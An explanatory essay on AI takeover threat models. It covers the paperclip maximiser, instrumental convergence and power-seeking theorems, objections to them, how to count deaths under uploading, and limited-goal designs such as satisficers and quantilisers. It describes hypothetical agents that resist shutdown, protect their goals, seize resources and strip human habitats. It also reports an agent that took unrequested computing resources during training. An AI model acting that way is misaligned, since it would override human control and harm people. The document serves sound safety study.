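# What would happen to people if an optimising agent converted the world's matter to its own ends

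## The scenario, and what counts as being spared

An optimising agent is a system that chooses its actions by how far they advance some objective. Philosophers and AI researchers have asked for decades what would happen to people if such an agent became far more capable than humans while pursuing an objective that left them out. The usual candidate is an artificial superintelligence, which *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) defines as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Conversion means turning matter, including living things, into whatever serves the agent's objective. The agent need not be hostile to have a use for human bodies, farmland, the sea and the rock under it, because they all consist of matter it could use.

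The standard example is the paperclip maximiser. Bostrom imagines well-meaning programmers who make a big mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals, so that its top goal is to make paperclips. It turns all of Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. It also resists any attempt to change its goal, since an agent that wanted something else would make fewer paperclips. *paperclip maximizer* (2022), a reference entry on the thought experiment, gives two reasons for choosing paperclips. Nobody expects a company to build such a machine, and paperclips carry little apparent danger or emotional load, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. A reader therefore can't blame the outcome on a sinister goal.

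This report assumes that the agent is powerful enough to convert the world's matter, and Bostrom gives reasons for that assumption. A superintelligence would plan better than any human opponent and would probably develop new technologies quickly, including molecular manufacturing, self-reproducing space probes and weapons able to disarm a nuclear state. The first superintelligence might have no rival. Whether any real system will become that powerful is a separate dispute.

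The idea predates the paperclip example. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, recalls a conversation from about 1990 in which Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, remarked that a machine trying to play perfect chess might turn the universe's resources into computers to help it do so. In the better-known version, a machine built to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, takes over all of Earth's resources to make supercomputers. It does this even though a proof, unlike a stock of paperclips, can be finished. An encyclopedia article, *Instrumental convergence*, credits this version to Minsky, while the Alignment Forum's entry on the *riemann hypothesis catastrophe* gives him only as a possible source. The Singularity Institute's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) discussed the case two years before Bostrom's paper.

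Yudkowsky (2008) wrote the best-known sentence about this scenario in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The AI neither hates you nor loves you, he said, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The sentence is part of an argument about molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things at the scale of molecules. An agent with this technology could rearrange all the matter in the solar system, and people would survive only if it considered the effect on them when choosing the new arrangement. An indifferent agent, whose objective gives people no weight in either direction, has no reason to do so. Because matter and energy help with almost any objective, a great many goals besides making paperclips would have the same result.

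The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom set out in 2012, holds that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal (one the agent values for its own sake). A very intelligent agent therefore needn't see paperclips as pointless. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) relates the thesis to Hume's view that reason serves the passions and can't generate them, so that an agent will use its intelligence to reach its goals and won't reason its way out of them. The main doubt, which comes from moral philosophy, is that there may be objective moral truths that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and act on. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) breaks this idea into three premises: moral realism (the truths exist), a cognitivism on which any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them,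 and an internalism on which knowing them compels the agent to obey. Philosophers contest all three, and the paper calls the package a "Tall Order" while conceding that it may hold. Yudkowsky, in an exchange reproduced by the economist Bryan Caplan (2016), includes the falsity of internalism in his statement of the thesis, so the thesis partly rests on a position in ethics that its defenders assume.

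A newer objection, in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), is that intelligence evolved in organisms that learn what they need to learn to survive and flourish, so it comes with values, and decision theory's clean separation between what an agent knows and what it wants is unrealistic. If so, an intelligent system must have some values that fit its origins, but it would take a further argument to show that those values protect people. A more useful caution is that the orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, not how likely it is. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) reads Bostrom's repeated "more or less" as indicating what is typically possible, with exceptions. Developers don't pick minds at random, and the thesis leaves open which goals their methods tend to produce.

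### The range of outcomes

A strict paperclip maximiser spares nobody, because it could make paperclips from people's atoms. But an agent's objective might give people a little weight, or somebody else might reward it for leaving them alone. In either case, it could spare them in several ways. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, compares some of these in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025), and the discussion beneath his post adds others. They appear here roughly in order of the resources the agent would give up, from most to least.

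The agent could leave Earth habitable by doing most of its mining and building elsewhere in space, or by limiting what it does on Earth enough to avoid catastrophic environmental damage. People would then go on living more or less where they live now.

The agent could instead keep people in a shelter or reservation while it boils the oceans and dismantles the biosphere. In Greenblatt's sketch, the agent expands at full speed until it has the industrial capacity to build shelters, pausing where the damage would otherwise kill people before they are inside. It then completes the expansion and perhaps improves the shelters as its resources grow. One commenter expected something closer to a "pretty nice zoo", which its keepers would also arrange to suit their own purposes.

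Uploading means scanning a brain and running the mind as software. Bostrom lists it among the benefits a friendly superintelligence might offer, as one route to an indefinite lifespan. Uploading is consensual only if the person adequately understood it and agreed to it. An agent could also upload people who had said no, or whom it never asked. The scan and the software might be identical either way, and the agent gets the same use out of the matter the person leaves behind.

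The agent could use even fewer resources by storing the scans without running them. A commenter on Greenblatt's post imagined it keeping them until it met, say, another AI that valued biological minds, and argued that this is effectively death because such a meeting is so unlikely. Greenblatt agreed that an upload nobody ever restarts counts as dead. He doubted this would happen, because running some uploads takes so few resources on a cosmic scale that any motive to do it should be enough.

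In the discussion of another essay, *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, one participant described an option that would use even fewer resources. A sufficiently stingy superintelligence could let everybody die without scanning them, then restart humanity at a convenient date from genetic data and Internet archives. This is the last option short of extinction with nothing kept, and the participant granted that it "kills the presently living humans, but preserves the future of humanity".

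### Death and extinction

Whether people "survive" some of these outcomes depends on what the word means, and Greenblatt defines his terms unusually explicitly. He defines a takeover as AI systems seizing effectively all the power of Earth's civilisation while acting egregiously against their developers' intentions and under no other human group's control. He excludes cases where the AIs gain this power through deals with humans that they largely honour, and cases where digital people, such as emulated human minds, hold an appreciable part of it.

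In his notes, Greenblatt counts someone as dead if their body dies, or if an agent modifies them without informed consent in a way that they would consider about as bad as dying or that turns them into an extremely different person. His example is an AI that rewires everyone's brain so that they highly approve of it. Uploading someone counts as death only if they didn't consent and wouldn't be fine with it on reflection, whether because of the upload itself or because they strongly dislike what happens to them afterwards.

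Extinction means that literally every human is dead, in the sense just given, within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. Greenblatt does not count it as extinction if people make an informed decision to die out or to change themselves into something very inhuman. So humanity might not be extinct even if no human bodies remained, as long as the uploads consented.

Other definitions are available. Many people would say that a person is alive only while their body is. At the far end, *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is concerned with "the future of humanity", by which it means all the later developments and minds that originate in present human civilisation, and it allows that in the distant future few or none of these may be biological humans. The three tests sort the outcomes differently:

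| Outcome | Is the person's body alive? | Is the person alive on Greenblatt's definition? | Does the future of humanity continue? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earth left habitable | Yes | Yes, unless the agent also alters their mind | Yes |
| Shelter or reservation | Yes | Yes, with the same exception | Yes |
| Uploading with consent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uploading without consent | No | Only if they would accept it on reflection | Yes |
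| Scans stored and never run | No | No | No |
| Everyone dies, humanity restarted from records | No | No | Arguably |
| Extinction with nothing kept | No | No | No |

Two forecasters could agree about every physical event and still report very different death tolls if they use different tests for who has been killed. Suppose an agent scans everybody on Earth without asking, runs the scans in comfortable surroundings and converts the planet. On the bodily test, it has killed the whole population. On Greenblatt's test, it has killed everyone who would still object after thinking it over, which might be a small minority or billions. On the third test, it has perhaps killed no one.

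Much depends on the phrase "on reflection". A commenter on Greenblatt's post thought that most people would eventually choose being uploaded to a vastly higher standard of living over dying or living on in a body at a modest standard. But the commenter also thought that most people, with their present beliefs, would call uploading closer to death than to survival. The commenter could imagine an AI deciding that it knew better than you what you would want after a month's thought. This makes the definition awkward, because in practice the agent would apply the test, and a person it had already uploaded could do little to contest the result.

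Greenblatt conceded that such cases are messy, but said that counting uploads without informed consent as deaths would not change his estimates much. Keeping bodies alive, he argued, takes the agent only slightly more resources than uploading, and he expects that an agent which spares people at all would often do so to respect what they want. The commenter thought an agent that spared people would be more likely to upload or store them, and on that view the answer depends largely on whether this counts as death. The definition therefore matters more the more one expects agents to choose uploading, and it matters most for the people who would refuse it.

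### Survival and control

People could survive a takeover in good health and still lose a great deal. Greenblatt notes that even without extinction, humans would be disempowered and the future would probably be much less good than it could have been. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats this as a likely outcome of the present course of AI development. In this outcome, AI systems with at least a slight regard for human welfare keep humanity going on a sliver of resources and take the rest. The resources at stake are those of the reachable universe, which the essay estimates at about 4 billion galaxies that a civilisation could still get to before cosmic expansion carries them out of reach.

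Life on the sliver need not be poor. The essay argues that a superintelligence that chose to keep humanity around would have no reason to do it badly, so people would have whatever their allotted resources could support. The agent would not have to run their lives either. Humans already obey the laws of physics in every detail without physics coercing their will, and the essay suggests that weaker minds could likewise make their own decisions in a world that a superintelligence governs. Physical limits would remain, because a given amount of matter supports only so much computation, and so no human mind could grow to match the agents in charge. Once the stars have burned out, a small endowment will also support a civilisation of a given size for less time than a large endowment would.

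The arrangement would also last only as long as the agent's regard for people did. One commenter called it a very fragile equilibrium, in which a slight fall in the value AIs placed on humans would lead to extinction, fast or slow. The essay's answer is that AIs able to prevent unintended drift in their own values would preserve a minimal concern for humanity indefinitely. That seems plausible if the agent has that concern to begin with and would want to preserve it. Either way, people would have no way to enforce the arrangement.

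How bad this outcome is depends on what one counts. Bostrom, discussing how a friendly superintelligence should divide its benefits, remarks that if they are vast enough, even a tiny share would guarantee a very long and very good life. Someone alive today might hardly notice the difference between having a sliver of the reachable universe and having all of it. Bostrom also warns of a "false utopia", a state that looks desirable from here but in which things essential to human flourishing have been permanently lost, and people could be comfortable in such a state. Anyone who cares about how many people will ever live would regard the lost galaxies as most of what was at stake. A commenter on Greenblatt's post similarly separated two kinds of doom, one in which everyone dies early and suddenly, and one in which vastly fewer humans are ever born and thrive than otherwise would have. The first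 leads to the second, but the second can happen without anyone dying early.

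## Why very different goals give an agent reason to take resources

A paperclip maximiser has an obvious use for matter, because paperclips consist of it. A machine whose only goal was to win at chess, or to calculate the digits of pi, might seem much safer. According to the instrumental convergence argument it isn't, because agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue many of the same means, including matter and energy. Writers often present this as a single step, but it runs together three claims:

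- Resources are useful for most goals.
- A capable agent will in fact try to get them.
- It will take the resources that people live on.

Hardly anyone denies that resources are useful. Most of the disagreement is about whether an agent would pursue them, and whether it would take them from people if it did. An agent needn't pursue everything that would be useful to it, and it could pursue resources without taking anybody's farmland.

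### The original argument

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. He goes through the steps of the argument using a chess-playing robot in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference presentation.

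The robot is an optimising agent, and Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on what its goal is or how engineers built it. Once it is powerful enough, it can change its own software or hardware. Learning faster would help with everything it did afterwards, so it has a strong reason to improve itself. An accidental change to its goal would also affect all its later actions, so, like the paperclip maximiser, it has reason to protect its current goal. To do that, it must first work out exactly what the goal is.

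Omohundro then appeals to the expected utility theorem from economics, which says roughly that an agent must behave as if it were maximising the expected value of some score over outcomes (its utility function), or else it can lose resources and get nothing in return. Suppose you prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. You would drive in circles, burning fuel and ending up no better off by your own standards. Competitors and natural selection push an agent to fix only the weaknesses that somebody currently exploits. A machine that could inspect and rewrite itself would have reason to fix the others too, if this didn't take too many resources, so Omohundro expects it to come close to the economist's ideal of a rational agent.

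The chess robot cannot play if somebody switches it off, so it has reason to stop them. It also has reason to acquire space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work), because having more of these helps with almost any goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later piece on Omohundro's website, adds detail to the chess example. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it has a motive to break into computers and rob banks. It would also prefer to get resources early, so that it could use them for longer and prevent others from using them.

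Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its usual form. Some instrumental values (things worth having as means) would make an agent's goal more likely to be achieved across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that the agent might resist. He means the kind of good reason people have to file a tax return, though most have no drive to do it.

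Bostrom argues that the value of resources depends on what the owner can do with them, and mature technology could turn matter and energy into nearly anything. A superintelligence without rivals might not need the status or comfort for which people mostly pile up wealth, but it could still use more resources than it needed to run its own mind. It could run faster or for longer, make backups, or build defences around whatever it cares about. Expansion would also become easier. After building one self-reproducing space probe, the agent could colonise much of the observable universe using little more than the resources needed to launch it, assuming nobody else was there. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to build computers that worked out the best arrangement of the planet. Whether a goal that seems finite, such as making exactly 32 paperclips, would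 protect anyone is a further question.

Bostrom adds several qualifications. An agent that cannot easily acquire or use resources may not find it worthwhile to get more. One that arrives late may find that others have already taken everything. An agent unsure whether it has rivals faces strategic considerations that he says nobody fully understands. These qualifications apply least to the agent in this report, which has no equal and can convert whatever it reaches.

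Omohundro and Bostrom each apply the argument to people in a single sentence. Omohundro says that the agent doesn't "particularly a priori care about who you hurt" in getting resources. Bostrom says that people might be threats and certainly are physical resources, so an agent calculating pi would destroy them once it expected that to yield more digits than cooperating with them. Both remarks are right about an agent that is indifferent to people, but that indifference is an assumption about its goal, which the usefulness of resources does not support. Omohundro's definition of a drive allows an agent's goal to counteract it.

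### What an indifferent agent does with a region

Benson-Tilsen and Soares, two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned this argument into mathematics in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). Their model is a universe made of separate regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. Its resources determine which actions it can take, and those actions may consume or produce resources. When the process ends, the agent scores each region by its final state and adds up the scores. It always follows a plan with the highest possible total. The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's score is the same whatever happens there.

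Suppose an agent is indifferent to what happens in a region where people live. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan extracts resources from that region if two conditions hold. First, the agent can eventually recover whatever resources it uses for the extraction, as solar panels eventually generate as much energy as it took to make them. Second, the extracted resources would let it achieve a higher score elsewhere than it could without them. A plan that leaves the region alone scores the same there as any other plan, but lower elsewhere than a plan that uses the region's resources, so it can't be optimal.

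A similar theorem covers an agent that cares somewhat about the region. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the best and worst scores the agent could give the region. If the extra score available elsewhere is greater than $\Delta$, every optimal plan still extracts resources from the region.

A cut-down version of their own example, which they call the Bit Universe, makes this concrete. There are two regions, the people's land and a factory site, and each contains a single bit. The land starts at 1 and the factory site at 0. The agent may "burn" a bit, which yields one unit of energy and leaves that bit permanently disordered (written X). It may also spend a unit of energy to flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. The agent's score is $p$ if the land ends at 1, plus $f$ if the factory site ends at 1. Ignoring plans that only waste energy, there are four outcomes to compare:

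| What the agent does | Land | Factory site | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | $p$ |
| Burns the factory site's bit | 1 | X | $p$ |
| Burns the land's bit and stops | X | 0 | $0$ |
| Burns the land's bit and uses the energy at the factory site | X | 1 | $f$ |

An indifferent agent places no value on the people's land ($p = 0$), so it burns the land whenever it would gain anything by doing so ($f > 0$). If $p$ is 3 and $f$ is 5, the agent cares about the land but still burns it. It leaves the land alone only if $p$ is at least as large as $f$. The protection people get therefore depends on how the agent's concern compares with what it could gain. In this tiny universe, the people's land is the only source of energy that helps, whereas a real agent would have others.

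An agent with other sources of resources might still strip Earth. Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss the physicist Frank Tipler's suggestion that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. They answer that a richer deposit elsewhere gives the agent no reason to skip this one. Anyone claiming that it would leave Earth alone must show that stripping Earth would use up more resources than it yields. They doubt this, since each square metre of land receives on the order of 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds on average about ten times that amount as chemical energy in living matter. Their argument seems right for an agent that can mine Earth and other sources at the same time. If mining Earth delays or displaces more valuable work elsewhere, that loss also counts against mining it, and whether Earth is still worth mining depends on physical details that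 the theorem leaves open.

The theorem guarantees only that the agent takes something from the region, which could be a little sunlight from an empty desert. The stronger conclusion, that the agent strips the region almost bare, comes from the Bit Universe. With more bits in each region and enough zeros elsewhere to fix, the agent burns all or all but one of the bits in the region it is indifferent to. It does so because every extra unit of energy remains useful and people can do nothing to make extraction use a lot of resources.

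An agent that cares about the people's region may not protect them much either. In the Bit Universe, an agent that gives their region positive weight still burns or sets to 1 nearly every bit in it, so if the people wanted some other pattern of ones and zeros, they would lose it. The agent's concern protects people only to the extent that its goals for their region resemble their own.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model makes strong assumptions. The agent finds the best plan as if it were more or less omniscient, it is not part of the world it acts on, and regions affect each other only through the resources it holds. The model accounts for other powerful agents only by assuming that the agent can predict what they will do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a less perfect agent would probably strip the same regions if it could figure out how, but don't claim to know at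 what point a limited system would start.

### Counting over goals

Benson-Tilsen and Soares show what an agent does if it has a certain kind of goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to draw conclusions about goals in general. They use Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical setting in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. The reward function, which specifies the reward for each state, represents the agent's goal. They keep the possible moves fixed and study how the best policy changes as the reward function varies.

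Suppose an agent cares only about the final state of the world and must decide, irrevocably, whether to strip a valley. If it leaves the valley alone, the only final state it can reach is V. If it strips the valley, it can use the materials to reach any one of three others, A, B or C. The rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these four states in 24 different orders. V gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so leaving the valley alone is optimal in those. Stripping it is optimal in the other 18, or three-quarters of the orders.

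Turner and colleagues generalise this kind of count. They start with any reward function and shuffle which states get which rewards. If the options one choice offers include a relabelled copy of the options another offers, then under suitable conditions on the environment, the choice with more options is better under at least half of the shuffled versions, setting ties aside. This holds for every starting reward function, so the result doesn't depend on picking a convenient one. Being shut down is usually a single state with no way out. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal for a patient agent to avoid shutdown, just as most would make it optimal to keep Pac-Man alive, even though few resemble the game's actual scoring.

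They also define power, as the agent's average ability to get what it might want. For a state $s$,

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right].$$

Here $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to later rewards, and $V^*_R$ is the largest total discounted reward it can collect from $s$ onwards under the reward function $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for the state the agent already occupies, because the agent cannot change it. The expectation averages over reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite when $\gamma$ is close to 1. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in V has power 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that has stripped the valley and can still choose among A, B and C has power 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

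The advantage grows with the number of options. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, raises the lower bound from one-half to three-quarters for a small example from the original paper. It adds that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make immediate death optimal for Pac-Man.

Three-quarters of the ways to shuffle the rewards favour stripping the valley, but that isn't the probability that a real AI system would do so, because nobody chooses an AI system's goals by shuffling. Turner and colleagues point out that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, although it may be hard to find one without bad incentives. Their results concern optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and in one of their examples seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. The theorem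 supports the claim that keeping options open is useful for most goals, but they only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They also say that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking policies disempower others.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad objects to the counting itself. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

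The same trick works on the valley example. Suppose that after leaving the valley alone, the agent can settle into any of four harmless internal states, so there are now four final states with the valley intact and three with it stripped. If all seven rewards differ, leaving the valley alone is optimal in four-sevenths of their possible orders. The proportion has changed only because one outcome is described in more detail.

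Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If counting states is a good guide to behaviour, developers can easily fix the problem by giving their systems a Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, we can't learn much about what it will do by counting states, and the original argument about shutdown fails too. I think the best reply is that matter makes a real difference to what an agent can build, whereas a different number of sheep makes almost none. But that reply depends on a view about which differences an agent's goal is likely to be about, and the mathematical argument was meant to work without one.

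### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad's main complaint is that defenders of the argument conflate three claims, each much stronger than the last: that something would help achieve many goals, that many agents are likely to pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument from usefulness to catastrophe must show that the agent has no such competing concerns or that its other goals overwhelm them.

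This objection fits the mathematics of Benson-Tilsen and Soares. In their model, the agent spares the land when its concern for the land exceeds what it could gain elsewhere, and Thorstad's scruples about bank robbery work the same way. Thorstad disagrees with them about which agents are likely to exist. His objection doesn't apply to an agent that is indifferent to people, but he argues that developers may never build one, or anything close enough to one to matter.

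Thorstad bases his case on how systems acquire their goals, and he accepts that training goes wrong. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys for their own sake and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. But misalignment comes in degrees, and even a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned. A catastrophe requires an agent that gives far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or one that values something else so highly that achievable amounts of it outweigh everything people stand to lose. Thorstad sees no example of misgeneralised goals close to that extreme, and he notes that many of the known cases involve very simple systems.

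He makes a similar point about shuffled goals. Most permutations of a decent person's values would make them a criminal, but upbringing doesn't pick among permutations at random. Inventing new crimes also doesn't make anyone more likely to commit one. An agent with a reasonable ability to learn values, trained on reasonable data, may likewise be unlikely to end up with a shuffled goal. It would still have to learn those values well enough that they hold up in situations its training never covered.

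To show that language models understand such things, Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider infecting every living human with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is evidence against the picture of a machine that takes a badly worded instruction literally and sees nothing wrong with the result. It is much weaker evidence about what a system would do when carrying out a long task with real tools. Orthogonality also implies that an agent can understand what people value without giving it any weight. Bostrom's pi calculator would behave well as long as cooperating with people produced more digits, so good behaviour from a system that still needs people is weak evidence of how a system that can do without them would behave.

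The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow disputes an earlier step. In a draft called *Instrumental Convergence?* he uses decision theory to study an imaginary agent, Sia, whose desires are chosen at random. He concludes that we shouldn't think her more likely than not to protect her own survival, improve her own cognition, develop new technology or acquire resources. If he is right, we can't even claim that agents would tend to pursue most of the goals on Bostrom's list.

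According to Thorstad, Gallow finds some bias towards keeping options open but doubts that it would lead an agent to disempower people. Getting rid of people also closes off options, since it leaves the agent with fewer others to interact with. And preferring choices that preserve options is different from doing everything possible to preserve them.

One reply is that Gallow's result depends on how he models Sia's choices. If she makes a single decision and her desires attach at random to its possible results, she has no general reason to favour resources. Resources are valuable because of what one can do with them later, so a fair test needs an action that gives something up now and lets the agent do more later. In the Bit Universe, burning the land is such an action, and the indifferent agent always takes it. I find this a persuasive defence of the claim that resources are useful. But it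 doesn't refute Gallow's broader lesson, which Thorstad endorses, that one can't conclude that an agent will be dangerous from almost no assumptions about its desires. Benson-Tilsen and Soares get their result by assuming that the agent is indifferent and that it can gain a surplus.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) summarises recent work by some philosophers, who argue that convergent drives may be more limited in when they arise, and in how far they outweigh other considerations, than the standard presentations suggest. Bostrom's qualifications already allow for part of this, because an agent that can't yet use extra matter easily has little reason to collect it, though that could change quickly once it had the technology.

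### Evidence from current systems

Researchers have begun to test language models for this sort of behaviour. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* presents *InstrumentalEval*, a benchmark for testing whether models trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards for what they do) are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. The benchmark gives a model a task, and a second language model grades the response against a rubric, looking for signs of self-preservation, resource acquisition, power-seeking or strategic deception.

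*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* applies this benchmark to checkpoints of the language model OLMo-3, which are versions saved at successive points in training. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check whether an answer is right. The checkpoints share most of their history, so a change in behaviour between them points towards the training that came in between. The benchmark has 76 tasks in six categories. A grading model scores each response between 0 and 1, and a threshold of 0.5 is applied to the scores to produce an "Instrumental Rate" for the model. The study also measures how often two grading models agree, which matters because a rate that changes with the grader doesn't reflect only the tested model's behaviour.

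A rate from 76 tasks is fairly coarse. One task moves it by 1.3 percentage points, and if we treat the tasks as a random sample, a rate near one-half has a standard error of almost six points. Each category has only about a dozen tasks on average, so the benchmark provides little evidence about resource acquisition alone. It also measures what models write in response to a described situation, and a model might be repeating a familiar story about AI. A high rate would show that the model readily produces such plans, but not whether it acts on them when it has the means.

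*The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, a forum post, quotes the developers of a language-model agent that used computing resources in ways nobody had requested while it was being trained to use tools. They say that no prompt asked for this and that it emerged as an instrumental side effect of autonomous tool use under reinforcement learning. The post presents the incident as a landmark because earlier cases mostly involved a model writing a few sentences in a setting contrived to push it towards something alarming.

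The case weakens the complaint that goals only go astray in toy environments, but it gives less support to the claim that the agent's behaviour was instrumental. To fit Omohundro's argument, the agent must have taken the resources because they helped with its task. Reinforcement learning can also produce unwanted actions that serve no purpose, if the system happens to try them during training and its rewards fail to discourage them. One could test between these explanations by changing the task so that extra computing power no longer helps and checking whether the agent still seeks it.

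How well these results predict the behaviour of a far more capable agent depends on what changes with capability. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be better at recognising what would serve their goals, so today's systems could understate the problem. Thorstad expects more capable systems, trained on a wider range of situations, to misunderstand what people want less often, in which case today's failures would overstate it. Both could be right, because Bostrom is describing skill in choosing means and Thorstad is describing which goals training produces. The behaviour of current systems is mostly evidence about whether agents will seek resources. None of these tests puts a model in a position to take the land and energy that people depend on, with enough power that nobody could punish it for doing so.

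## Whether a limited objective would protect people

The agent in the Bit Universe burns the people's land because another unit of energy always improves its score. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that even an agent with a goal it can finish, such as making exactly one million paperclips, might convert the planet, because it could use the extra matter to check its count.

Suppose the agent scores 1 if it has made exactly a million paperclips and 0 otherwise. It has made and counted them, but it estimates a one-in-a-million chance that it has failed because a sensor is faulty or a memory is false. It could stop there, or it could turn a mountain range into inspection equipment that would catch and correct nine errors out of ten. The equipment would cut the chance of failure to one in ten million and raise the expected score from 0.999999 to 0.9999999.

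The gain is only 0.0000009, but an agent that maximises its expected score chooses whichever option scores higher, however small the difference. If it has no other use for the mountains, it has no reason to forgo the gain. Another round of equally good equipment would add 0.00000009, and so on. Bostrom writes that a reasonable agent "never assigns exactly zero probability" to having failed, so it always has a reason to check again. He had already made this argument in 2012 about an agent that wants 32 paperclips, provided that no other action has a higher expected utility.

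After the first count, all the matter in the universe is worth at most a millionth of a point to this agent, so it would stop if sparing people's land were worth more to it than that. It would also stop if converting the mountains had a two-in-a-million chance of wrecking the paperclips it had already made. A limited goal doesn't protect people by itself, but it makes them much easier to protect. The exception is an agent that must also keep its paperclips in existence, because somebody might melt one down, which makes people a hazard.

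A deadline addresses the counting argument more directly. If the goal is for a million paperclips to exist at noon on Friday, nothing the agent does after that can affect whether it succeeded, though it could still do a lot of damage before then.

### Settling for less than the best

A satisficing agent accepts any plan that is good enough. Its designers might tell it to stop once it is 95% sure it has made a million paperclips, and it would then gain nothing by converting more matter. But a plan that converts the whole Earth also gives at least a 95% chance of a million paperclips, and the threshold doesn't determine which acceptable plan the agent picks. Bostrom's reply, according to a commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, is that the agent might not reach 95% in a way that humans would find intuitive. The commentary's author doesn't know what to make of this.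 The choice of plan depends largely on how the agent searches. If it considers ordinary plans first, it will probably find a factory long before it finds a way to dismantle a planet. Designers could also tell it to choose the acceptable plan that uses the least matter, but the protection would then come mostly from that instruction rather than from the limited objective.

Stuart Armstrong points out in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that a maximiser achieves at least as high an expected score as a satisficer with the same goal, because it never passes up a better option. An agent that can rewrite itself may therefore find that the easiest acceptable plan is to become a maximiser. It could also build one and leave it running.

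In an example from a commenter on Armstrong's post, Sally is content with any expected prize of at least nine paperclips. She enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down she gets ten. Sally knows she would accept the nine, so her expected prize is 8.5, which is below her threshold. A maximiser would turn down the nine to get ten, so its expected prize would be nine. Sally can therefore meet her target by turning herself into a maximiser before the toss.

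Other commenters objected that Sally needn't rewrite herself if she can choose a whole strategy in advance, including refusing the nine. One proposed putting the limit into the score, so that an agent scores 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. This agent would score worse if it became a paperclip maximiser. Armstrong replied that it is already a maximiser with a bounded score, and he and the commenter agreed that they were mostly arguing about words.

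The choice of limit still affects what the agent would do. If it needs an expected total of nine paperclips, it would accept a $10^{-100}$ chance of $10^{101}$ paperclips, because the expected total is ten. If its score counts paperclips only up to nine, it would reject that gamble, but it would have a reason to keep checking that it has nine.

Quantilising limits how hard the agent searches for a high score. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it for goals that leave out something people care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

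A quantiliser starts with a distribution $P$ of plans that its designers trust, such as the plans a competent person might choose. It ranks these by score, keeps the top fraction $q$, and picks one at random in proportion to the original probabilities. The formula for this rule in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) implies that the agent chooses any plan $x$ with probability at most $P(x)/q$. If one in a million human plans would ruin the Earth and the agent samples from the top hundredth, the chance that it picks a ruinous plan is at most one in 10,000. A maximiser would certainly pick such a plan if it scored highest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it.

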